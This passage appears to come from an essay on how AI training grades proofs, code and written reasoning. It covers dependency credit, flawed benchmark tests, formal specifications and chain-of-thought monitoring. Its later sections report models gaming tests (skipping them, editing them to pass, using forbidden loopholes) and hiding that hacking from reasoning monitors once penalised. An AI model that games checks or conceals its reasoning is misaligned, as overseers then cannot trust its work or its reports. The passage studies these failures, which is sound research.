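All three steps are valid and the answer is right, but it doesn't depend on steps 1 and 2. PROOF-R1 detects this by tracing the stated dependencies backwards from the final conclusion. The result, which Zhang and colleagues call the answer-supporting dependency closure, contains step 3 and the two premises it depends on.

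The closure determines which steps receive credit for the answer. Let $\hat{A}$ be the GRPO term for the response, and let $m_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is in the closure and 0 if it isn't. Step $t$ gets

$$A_t = \lambda_v A^v_t + \lambda_o\, m_t\, \hat{A},$$

where $A^v_t$ depends on how well the step passed its checks, and $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_o$ are weights. Steps 1 and 2 get no credit for the correct answer, and they would get no blame for a wrong one. They can still earn $A^v_t$ for being valid, so the method doesn't remove all reward for idle steps.

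Tracking dependencies also shows more precisely how errors spread. If step 1 were invalid, step 2 would fail because it cites step 1, but step 3 would be unaffected. First-error propagation would mark all three as wrong.

Even when a proof passes every check, the verdict doesn't show which steps the answer needed. A reader can work this out from the text if the stated dependencies are accurate. But a model could cite an irrelevant step to bring it into the closure, and the solver would still accept the inference, since an extra premise never stops a conclusion from following. PROOF-R1's separate check that each step correctly applies its named rule would have to catch this.

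The tactics in a Lean proof may not show which facts the proof used. The successful proof of the 1960 problem includes a fact named `h_5` that no later line mentions. But the tactic `nlinarith` can use any available fact without naming it, so a reader would have to examine the detailed proof to find out whether it used `h_5`.

Zhang and colleagues tested the contribution of each part by removing it. The table shows results, as percentages, on the hard problems in ProverQA, a collection of logic problems. "Valid steps" is the share of steps that pass the solver's check, and "valid steps, right rule" also requires the named rule to be correct.

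| Model | Version | Correct answers | Valid steps | Valid steps, right rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without step checks | 37.86 | 40.16 | 11.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without closure | 41.37 | 44.18 | 16.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 44.89 | 58.74 | 19.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without step checks | 90.28 | 82.52 | 57.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without closure | 89.61 | 93.55 | 85.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full method | 92.63 | 93.55 | 90.22 |

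For the stronger model, Qwen3-8B, adding the closure raised accuracy by three points without changing the share of valid steps, as one would expect if the closure taught the model which valid steps to take. Losing the step checks hurt the weaker model's answers more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models first need help making valid steps, while strong ones benefit more from learning which steps the answer needs.

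Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two rewards would change the model's parameters. An angle of 0° would mean the same direction, 180° would mean opposite directions, and at 90° a small change that improved one reward would have no immediate effect on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the angle was 96.6° in the early layers and rose to 126.6° in the last, so the rewards partly worked against each other. They conclude that formal correctness and support for the answer need separate training signals. But the second reward also depends on whether the answer is right, so the angle doesn't isolate the difference between a valid step and a useful one.

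The combined direction was less than 90° from the step-check reward's direction in all 196 blocks of parameters examined, and from the closure-based reward's direction in 195. A small update in the combined direction should therefore improve both rewards. But this result would be hard to avoid, because the two rewards' directions had similar strengths. Overall, one was 1.14 times as strong as the other, and at that ratio their sum is within 90° of both unless they are more than about 151° apart.

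### Whether it is the right theorem

Some of the proofs that Lean now checks are too long for anyone to read. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and that the proof is about fourteen million lines long. Trust in such a proof depends on Lean's kernel, the axioms, and the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

The kernel can contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a bug that affected Lean's soundness, its guarantee against accepting false theorems. Checking the same proof with several independently written kernels offers some protection. Andrew Sutherland's files on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, cited in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), record that six kernels accepted the proof and that it uses only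 the three standard axioms.

Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't show whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. In the problem about the line, a careless translator might write $y(x - 3) = -3x + 14$, which moves the line three units to the right instead of down. That equation is true and easy to prove, so Lean would accept the proof. Step labels wouldn't help, because every tactic would be sound and the mistake would be in the statement. Training carries the same risk, since Ji and colleagues used a language model to translate their training problems into Lean. Verified programs also have this weakness when their specifications are wrong.

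A much larger case arose in 2026, when OpenAI used AI to prove the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the strong nuclear force. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof and wrote in a series of statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that a computer determines whether such a proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced.

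At the start of November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and with OpenAI's informal account. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak", because it didn't establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

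The original theorem was true but weaker than the announced result, so a proof of it could have passed every kernel, with every tactic labelled sound, and still left part of that result unproved. Finding the gap required people who knew what properties a Yang–Mills theory must have. In this case the construction also met the stronger tests, so the fault was in the specification rather than the mathematics.

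Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean can list the axioms and lemmas that a theorem uses, but it doesn't record who first had an idea. Someone who discovered the construction independently could write the same code as someone who took it from a published paper, so examining the code isn't enough to settle whose work it is, as with the copied El Greco.

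## Code judged by tests

Most programs come without a proof of correctness, so developers usually run a program on some inputs and compare its output with the correct results. Benchmarks for AI coding have mostly done the same. The model still submits a text made of steps, as it does when it writes a proof, but the checker may never examine it.

### A function with no wrong line

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, leap years are the years divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A model writes this function, in which `%` gives the remainder after division:

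```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The developer tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2000, and it gives the right answer each time. It would fail on 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year.

The function is wrong for three years in every 400, or 0.75%. A test on 100 randomly chosen years would miss the fault 47% of the time, and a tester would need about 400 random years for a 95% chance of finding it. Someone who knows the rule about centuries could find it by testing a single well-chosen year.

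It is hard to say which step is wrong. The one working line does what it appears to do, and a correct function could contain the same line. One repair leaves it untouched and adds a line above it:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return year % 400 == 0
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A second repair adds the missing condition to the original line. That line counts as faulty if we have this repair in mind, but sound if we are thinking of the first one. The faulty induction argument had the same problem, but a grader could at least mark its conclusion as not following from the earlier lines. A line of code is an instruction and draws no conclusion, so it can be wrong only in relation to what the program is supposed to do.

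This is why tested code fits the product rule badly. A test suite's verdict is also a product, but its factors belong to inputs instead of steps:

$$V = t_{2023} \times t_{2024} \times t_{2000},$$

where $t_x$ is 1 if the program gives the right output for $x$. Each factor can depend on every line that runs for that input. A pass shows that all the tested outputs were right, and leaves the labels of the lines open.

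Suppose a second model writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return True
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The line `return True` treats every century year as a leap year, so a reviewer could reasonably mark it as wrong. The test on 2000 runs that line, but the function still passes. Since every century year is divisible by 4, this function gives the same output as the first one for every year. No test can tell the two programs apart, even though one has a wrong line and the other only has a missing condition. By the test for recoverability, the labels of the lines can't be recovered from the program's behaviour, even on all inputs.

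### Four things that "the outcome" can mean

People use "the outcome" of a programming task for at least four different artifacts, and whatever the artifact leaves out becomes process.

| What counts as the outcome | What becomes process |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour on the given tests | Behaviour on other inputs, and the code itself |
| Behaviour on all inputs | How the code is written and organised |
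| The source text, as a maintainer would review it | The commands, failed attempts and order of edits behind it |
| The record of edits and commands | Any reasoning between the actions |

The first leap-year function passes if the outcome is its behaviour on the three tests, but fails if the outcome is its behaviour on all inputs. Another function could divide the year by 400 and look up the remainder in a typed-out list of the 97 remainders that belong to leap years. It would behave correctly on all inputs, but a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project's code, would probably refuse it. A maintainer who approved the repaired function might change their mind on learning from the record that the model had found the hidden tests and copied the expected results before writing the function.

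Each artifact in the table contains at least as much information as the one above it. Replaying the edits produces the source text. Given the rules of the programming language, the text determines the behaviour on all inputs, including those used in the tests. Labels therefore never get harder to recover further down the table.

Something can be recoverable yet hard to compute, and programs are an extreme case. A program's source text determines whether it behaves as required on all inputs, but Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program. A checker has to sample the behaviour with tests, ask someone to judge the text, or require a proof along with the program.

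### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge models' solutions to 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code as it stood before someone fixed it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model's change then has to pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and should continue to pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything the tests cover.

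METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured what happens when the outcome is the source text instead. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

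Reviewers disagree, so METR also submitted 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had already merged into their official code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, compared with 35 points lower without it.

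The reasons for rejection fall in different rows of the table. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so they behaved wrongly on inputs the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which are faults only in the text of the code. The mix of reasons varied by model. Acceptance hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than the Anthropic models'.

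METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, this was about 50 minutes when tests judged the code and 8 minutes when maintainers did. The benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between them is large.

The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise after a reviewer's comments. Newer models might also do better. METR also had to decide what the maintainers should judge. It removed leftover debugging files from nearly all of the changes, because nobody had told the models to clean up, and it asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, which a maintainer would normally want. Both decisions favoured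 the models, so the gap would have been wider without them.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail a program that does what the task description asks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or description.

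In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the description didn't mention. In one problem, the task is to build a tool that draws diagrams of Python code showing the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose. A model that gives its function another name fails before any test of the diagrams can run, even if its solution works. In effect, these tests check a piece of the source text rather than the program's behaviour.

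In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. One problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, concerns a function that solves equations of the form $x^n = a$ using remainders after division by $p$. According to the description, the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$. The original developer had fixed this bug along with two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

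OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, and the 59.4% is a share of those. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR had found a much lower share. It showed its maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they would have accepted a failed change for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as 19%. The studies also differed in what they counted, since OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct change, while METR looked for correct changes that the tests had rejected.

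OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered nearly impossible to solve from the description. One task's tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The passing code looks the same whether the model worked out what was needed or remembered it.

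OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. Some of these tasks had overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, or misleading instructions, all of which can make good code fail. Others had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

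The best pass rate on these tasks had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 73%, even by the agents' lower count. So the leading model must have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks by that count, or 42% by the engineers' count. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether it guessed the unstated requirements, remembered the solutions, or submitted incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch.

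### Grading the text as well

A newer benchmark tries to grade code as a maintainer would. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how the company Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, worked with more than 20 open-source developers. Each spent over 40 hours per task turning their own standards into criteria. Some of the criteria are "blockers", faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. If $b_j$ is 1 when a change passes blocker $j$, $q_i$ is 1 when it passes item $i$ of the full list of criteria, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the score is

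$$S = (b_1 \times b_2 \times \cdots \times b_m) \times \sum_i w_i q_i.$$

A change scores 0.7 if it passes every blocker and items worth 70% of the weight, but it scores 0 if it fails even one blocker. The score is again a product, but its factors are now requirements that the whole change must meet. A failed blocker may show exactly what is wrong with the change without showing which line is at fault.

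The criteria use several kinds of check:

| Check | What it examines |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden tests | Behaviour on chosen inputs |
| Hidden tests that a language model has adapted to the submitted code | The same, without insisting on particular names |
| Build and style commands | Whether the code compiles, follows the style rules and leaves existing features working |
| The model's own tests, run on the old code | Whether those tests detect the original fault |
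| Limits on files and lines changed | Whether the change stays within the task |
| Review by a language model | Design, readability and the project's conventions |

Having a model adapt the tests would deal with the `get_annotation` problem, since the model could replace the name. But the verdict would then depend on that model, which could accidentally weaken a test while rewriting it.

The fourth check accepts a model's tests only if they fail on the code from before the change. For the leap-year function, a test that 2024 is a leap year passes on the faulty version and so provides no evidence of a repair. A test that 1900 is not a leap year fails on the faulty version and is accepted. But a test that always fails would also be accepted, so the tests need to be run on the new code too.

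In one FrontierCode task, a solution can fail because of how its code is written, even if the program's output is correct. A C++ project needs a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and the whole project should use it. A blocker requires the code to send every line of a multi-line warning through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same message either way, but if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. Even a perfect check of the program's current behaviour on all inputs would miss this fault, because it affects behaviour only after somebody edits the program.

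Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, raised the standard. It added criteria for thoroughness, which cover requirements that a model should infer from the project without being told. If the description reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related piece of code, a thorough change fixes both. These are some of the scores on the new version and the old one:

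| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Models that scored similarly on the old version are now far apart, and SWE-2 has fallen behind two models that it used to beat. Cognition made the criteria stricter and changed the tasks at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall is due to each change. The new tasks come from more projects, and their reference solutions alter 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The scores are weighted averages, so 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's changes.

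Human code often fell short of the new standard too. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews repeatedly found subtle faults in the originals. Similarly, METR found that maintainers rejected about a third of the already merged changes they were shown. A maintainer reading the code considers more than a test suite checks, but the maintainer's judgment is also less stable.

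### Programs that come with a proof

For some programs, a machine can check behaviour on all inputs, given a formal specification and a proof that the code meets it. In the programming language Dafny, developers write the specification next to the code. Verus does something similar for Rust programs. Both translate the code and specification into logical formulas and use an automated solver to look for a proof, often with hints from the developer. In Lean, a developer can write a program and prove a theorem about it, and Lean checks the proof.

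In Dafny, the faulty leap-year function with a correct specification looks like this:

```dafny
method IsLeap(year: nat) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures leap <==> (year % 4 == 0 &&
                     (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))
{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The part after `ensures` is a postcondition, a claim that must hold whenever the method finishes. Here it states the full Gregorian rule. Dafny would reject the method because the code doesn't satisfy the rule for every natural number. It would do so without running the method on any year, so a tester wouldn't have to think of trying 1900.

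As with automated tactics in Lean, a rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because the solver sometimes fails to find the proof even when the program is correct. This happens especially in programs with loops, for which the developer usually has to supply an invariant, a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats.

Intermediate claims of this kind make a program look much more like a proof. In Hoare logic, a developer writes a claim before and after each line. Let $P_0, P_1, \ldots, P_n$ be the claims around a sequence of $n$ lines. Line $i$ is valid if, whenever $P_{i-1}$ is true before it runs, $P_i$ is true afterwards. The completeness term $c$ is 1 if $P_n$ implies the postcondition. If every line is valid and $c$ is 1, the program meets its specification whenever it finishes, so the product rule applies again.

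The labels now depend on the claims, though. Suppose the developer of the faulty function writes, after its only line, "`leap` is true exactly when the year is divisible by 4". The line is valid, and the failure appears in the completeness term, because this claim doesn't imply the Gregorian rule. If the developer writes the Gregorian rule there instead, the line is invalid. The code and the verdict are the same in both cases, but the error moves because the developer claimed something different about the line.

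Once the proof passes, testers no longer need to worry about untested inputs, as long as the verification tool and the compiler work correctly. Speed, readability and ease of later changes are still open unless the specification covers them, and the `LOG_WARNING()` fault would survive most specifications that anyone would think to write. The larger risk is that the specification is weak or wrong. This table shows which of three leap-year programs would meet each of four specifications:

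| Specification | "Divisible by 4" | Always answers "no" | Full Gregorian rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says "leap" exactly when the Gregorian rule does | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| If it says "leap", the year is divisible by 4 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Says "leap" exactly when the year is divisible by 4 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Follows the Gregorian rule for years from 1901 to 2099 | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

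The second specification is too weak. A correct program meets it, but so does a program that never finds a leap year. The third is wrong, so it would reject the correct program and accept the faulty one. The fourth may be reasonable. The only century year between 1901 and 2099 is 2000, which was a leap year, so "divisible by 4" gives the right answer throughout that range. Whether the missing condition is a fault depends on which years the program has to handle.

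A hidden test suite acts as a partial specification, and the two OpenAI audits show how often experienced people get such specifications wrong. Tests with low coverage resemble the second row, and tests that check for the wrong details resemble the third. A formal specification removes the need to choose sample inputs, but its author can still leave out a requirement or add an unwanted one. A proof that the code meets the specification can't reveal these mistakes, for the same reason that Lean's kernels couldn't reveal that the first Yang–Mills theorem was too weak.

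One remedy is to test the specification. A developer can take the incorrect pair "1900, leap" and check whether the specification rules it out. Only the first of the two specifications does. These checks still cover only a sample of cases, so the developer may choose the wrong examples, but a short specification is usually easier to examine than a long program.

### Rewarding single edits

Developers who train coding models can also reward parts of an attempt. Kim and Yun could label each Lean tactic because Lean reports whether it worked on the goal in front of it. An ordinary edit to a program has no such goal. A simple substitute is to run the tests after every edit and reward the change in the share that pass. If $p_k$ is that share after edit $k$, the reward is

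$$r_k = p_k - p_{k-1}.$$

A step is then one edit, however many lines it changes. Suppose a model starts from a function that always returns `False` and reaches the Gregorian rule in three edits. The last two columns show the rewards with the original three tests and with 1900 added:

| Edit | What the function returns afterwards | Reward, three tests | Reward, four tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
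| 1 | Divisible by 4 | +0.67 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Divisible by 4 and not by 100 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | The same, or divisible by 400 | +0.33 | +0.25 |

With four tests, the second edit corrects 1900 and breaks 2000, so it earns nothing, although it adds half of the missing condition. With three tests, the same edit looks like a mistake. In that case, a model that stopped after the first edit would earn the same total as one that went on to write the correct function, and it would avoid the penalty for the second edit.

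The rewards always add up to the final share of passing tests minus the initial share, because the intermediate values cancel, as in Jia and colleagues' example of adding up changes. The step rewards therefore favour the same final programs as a single reward for the share of tests passed. They may help the model learn sooner which edits mattered, but they can't make up for a missing test.

Test results also give no credit to actions that leave the code unchanged. A model may need to read a file or reproduce a bug before it can fix anything, but these commands don't change any test result. Rollout labels can give such actions credit. If two of eight continuations pass the tests when they start before the model reads the file, and six of eight pass when they start afterwards, reading the file raised the estimated chance of success from 0.25 to 0.75, so the step gets a credit of 0.5. However,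 the developer has to restore the project to the same state for every continuation and run the tests sixteen times to label one command.

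## The thinking behind the finished text

A finished proof or program usually comes at the end of a longer search. The model may have tried several approaches, run code to test a guess, and abandoned most of what it wrote. Someone who grades only the finished text does not see these steps.

Suppose the task is to prove that 8,051 isn't a prime number, and a model submits one line: 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can check the multiplication, and nothing is missing from the proof. The model could have found it in at least four ways:

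- It divided 8,051 by each prime number in turn and succeeded with the twenty-third, 83.
- It noticed that 8,051 is $90^2 - 7^2$, which equals $(90-7)(90+7)$.
- It argued that, because 8,051 ends in 1, one factor must end in 3 and the other in 7, and then tried pairs of that kind. The argument is invalid, since 1 × 1 and 9 × 9 also end in 1, but here it leads to the right factors.
- It opened a file of answers that the user had told it not to read.

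All four trajectories end in the same proof, and its only step is valid. The steps of the search deserve different labels, but nobody could recover those labels from the proof.

A user who only wants to know whether 8,051 is prime has little reason to care how the model found the factors. A developer training the model has more reason to care, because when a proof passes, GRPO also rewards the reasoning that led to it, even if no grader reads that reasoning. If this proof passes while other attempts fail, the update makes the model more likely to repeat the bad argument about last digits, or to open the answer file.

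### Four levels

Grading the proof is process supervision relative to the theorem, because the grader checks the argument as well as the claim. Relative to the search, it is outcome supervision. The same thing happens at each level of the work:

| Level | What a grader sees | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem | The claim, and whether it is true | "8,051 is not prime" |
| Proof | Every inference the model submits | 83 × 97 = 8,051 |
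| Written reasoning | Drafts, failed attempts and tool calls | The 22 failed divisions, or the command that opened the answer file |
| Internal computation | Numbers inside the network | Whatever led the model to write "try 83" |

A program has the same levels, with its specification in place of the theorem.

It is unclear what a step label would mean at the lowest level, the arithmetic inside a language model. The model writes each token by passing the text so far through many layers of this arithmetic. A multiplication isn't a claim, so a grader can't judge whether it follows from an earlier one. Researchers can work out what some of the numbers represent, but nobody can check them line by line as Lean checks a proof. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought accept that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts every layer to make the whole network perform well.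 A grader who labels every written step is therefore still grading the outcome of the computation that produced it.

### Approving a printed plan

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, raised this as an objection to process-based systems. In Byrnes's example, someone asks an AI system how to make cheaper lidar, a laser sensor used in some self-driving cars. The system thinks, then prints a first step, which is to list the technical approaches and the cost of their parts. It thinks again, prints a smaller step, such as searching every paper and patent on the subject, and continues in this way. People audit some of the printed steps, and their ratings provide the training signal.

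The description a system prints may not show what it is actually doing. Byrnes argues that each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen, so calling the method "process-based" is "almost a shell game". The developers have a plan for auditing the printed steps, but they can only hope that the thinking resembles them.

A printed step can also include claims about the system's thinking, which an auditor can't check. In another of Byrnes's examples, the system prints that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes buying the relevant safety standard for $225. The purchase would waste money if the system already knew the answer. Auditors can ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but the system may know things that they don't. Training favours whatever text gets the best rating, whether or not the uncertainty is real.

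Audits are still useful, because the auditors supervise the plan and would give an openly harmful one a low rating. But approving the plan doesn't mean approving the thinking behind it. Byrnes later concluded that the proposal, which came from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, didn't depend on seeing the thinking, because its safety was supposed to come from keeping the consequences of actions out of training.

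### Keeping the unseen part small

Stuhlmüller and Byun had in effect already answered the objection. They want to limit both the computation that nobody can follow and the unreadable information that passes between steps. One of their examples is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A system would find candidate studies, then determine whether each one's participants resembled that person, whether it was a randomized trial, and how likely it was to be biased. Each of these questions takes only a little thinking, and a person can check each answer separately.

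If a system could pass unreadable notes from step to step, many short computations could add up to a long one that nobody saw. If only readable text passes between steps, any reasoning that continues beyond one step has to go through that text, although the system could in principle hide a code in its wording.

Standard language models have a similar built-in limit. Information moves up through a fixed number of layers and returns to the bottom only when the model writes a token. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the written text.

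If each unseen stretch of computation were very short, Byrnes would stop worrying that the system might use it to plan something dangerous, but would doubt that the system could do much useful work. Some of the history that Stuhlmüller and Byun recount supports this doubt. Researchers in computer vision and language processing started with structured systems, then replaced them with networks trained end to end, which performed much better on standard benchmarks.

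More recent evidence suggests that the unseen part of a model's reasoning will grow unless developers deliberately restrain it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing anything down when their base model is better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. OpenAI treats the ability as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model's reasoning is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

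### Penalties on written reasoning

A developer could respond by moving the boundary down a level and letting the grader read the reasoning as well as the finished text. In the example, the grader would then see the bad argument about last digits and the command that opened the answer file.

Reading a model's reasoning helps to catch cheating. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a model partly finished code and told it to make all the tests pass. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it and was far better at spotting attempts to subvert the tests when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. In one case, the model wrote that it could define a function to skip every test, and then did so.

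The researchers next lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model cheated less often and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one attempt, the model reasoned about why a value might be increasing at the wrong time, without any clear sign of a plan to cheat, and then edited the test to always pass. The monitor saw only the reasoning, so one that also read the edits might have caught such a crude change.

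A small calculation shows why the penalty had both effects. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and loses 1 if its reasoning triggers the monitor:

| Attempt | Tests | Penalty | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes open cheating worthless, but it gives silent cheating the same reward as an honest solution. The model may learn to solve the tasks it can, but silent cheating is the only way to earn the reward on tasks it can't solve.

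In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a case in which Google had done this by accident. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had also affected a model's written reasoning. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google studied a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

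If we treat the 26% rise as a rise in the number of hacks, we can work out what happened for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks became about four times as common. A developer who counted only hacking terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

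Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. There the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The penalty may not have caused the increase in hacking, since models often discover more hacks as training continues. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

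Training can therefore make written reasoning a worse guide to what the model did, just as it can with final answers. From the reasoning alone, a grader could have identified almost nine in ten hacks at the start of Google's run, but fewer than two in three by the end. Once reasoning affects the reward, it becomes part of what the model produces for the grader and may stop being a record of how the model reached its answer. In the example, the model might stop writing the bad argument about last digits and write only "try 83 × 97". Every written step would then be acceptable, even if the model still used the bad argument in its internal computation.

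### How much ungraded reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning is an incomplete record even when nobody has penalized it. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models hints about the answers to some questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

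The researchers also trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, where written reasoning is more useful, and rewarded only the outcome. Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. These were multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without writing much. A model has to write out more of its work for a long proof, so the rates for proofs could be quite different.

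A training method can also put pressure on reasoning that no grader reads. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to use them, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. A model trained with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match its actions, a mismatch that was absent in a model trained without the penalty.

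A KL penalty discourages a model from drifting too far from the way it wrote before training. If $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_0$ is the original one and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, a common form of the reward is

$$R - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. $R$ may depend only on the final code, but the sum covers every token, including the reasoning. The original model would rarely have written an open plan to cheat, so leaving the plan out may reduce the penalty. That would explain the difference, but with only two runs it could also be chance.

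Rewards for the finished text can also affect the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this "spillover". For example, if a grader penalizes certain statements in a model's answers, the model may learn to avoid them in its reasoning too. A developer who never grades reasoning therefore reduces the training pressure on it but doesn't remove it.

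### The case for grading reasoning anyway

Rewarding only the proof can reinforce the argument about last digits, but grading the reasoning lets a developer discourage it. Similarly, Shao and colleagues' verifier wrote better analyses once another model began checking them for faults the verifier had invented.

Some evidence also suggests that light pressure does more good than harm. OpenAI concluded from its 2025 experiments that a little optimization of the reasoning can produce models that are more capable and better aligned. It still advised developers to be extremely cautious, because it is hard to tell when a model begins to hide its intentions.

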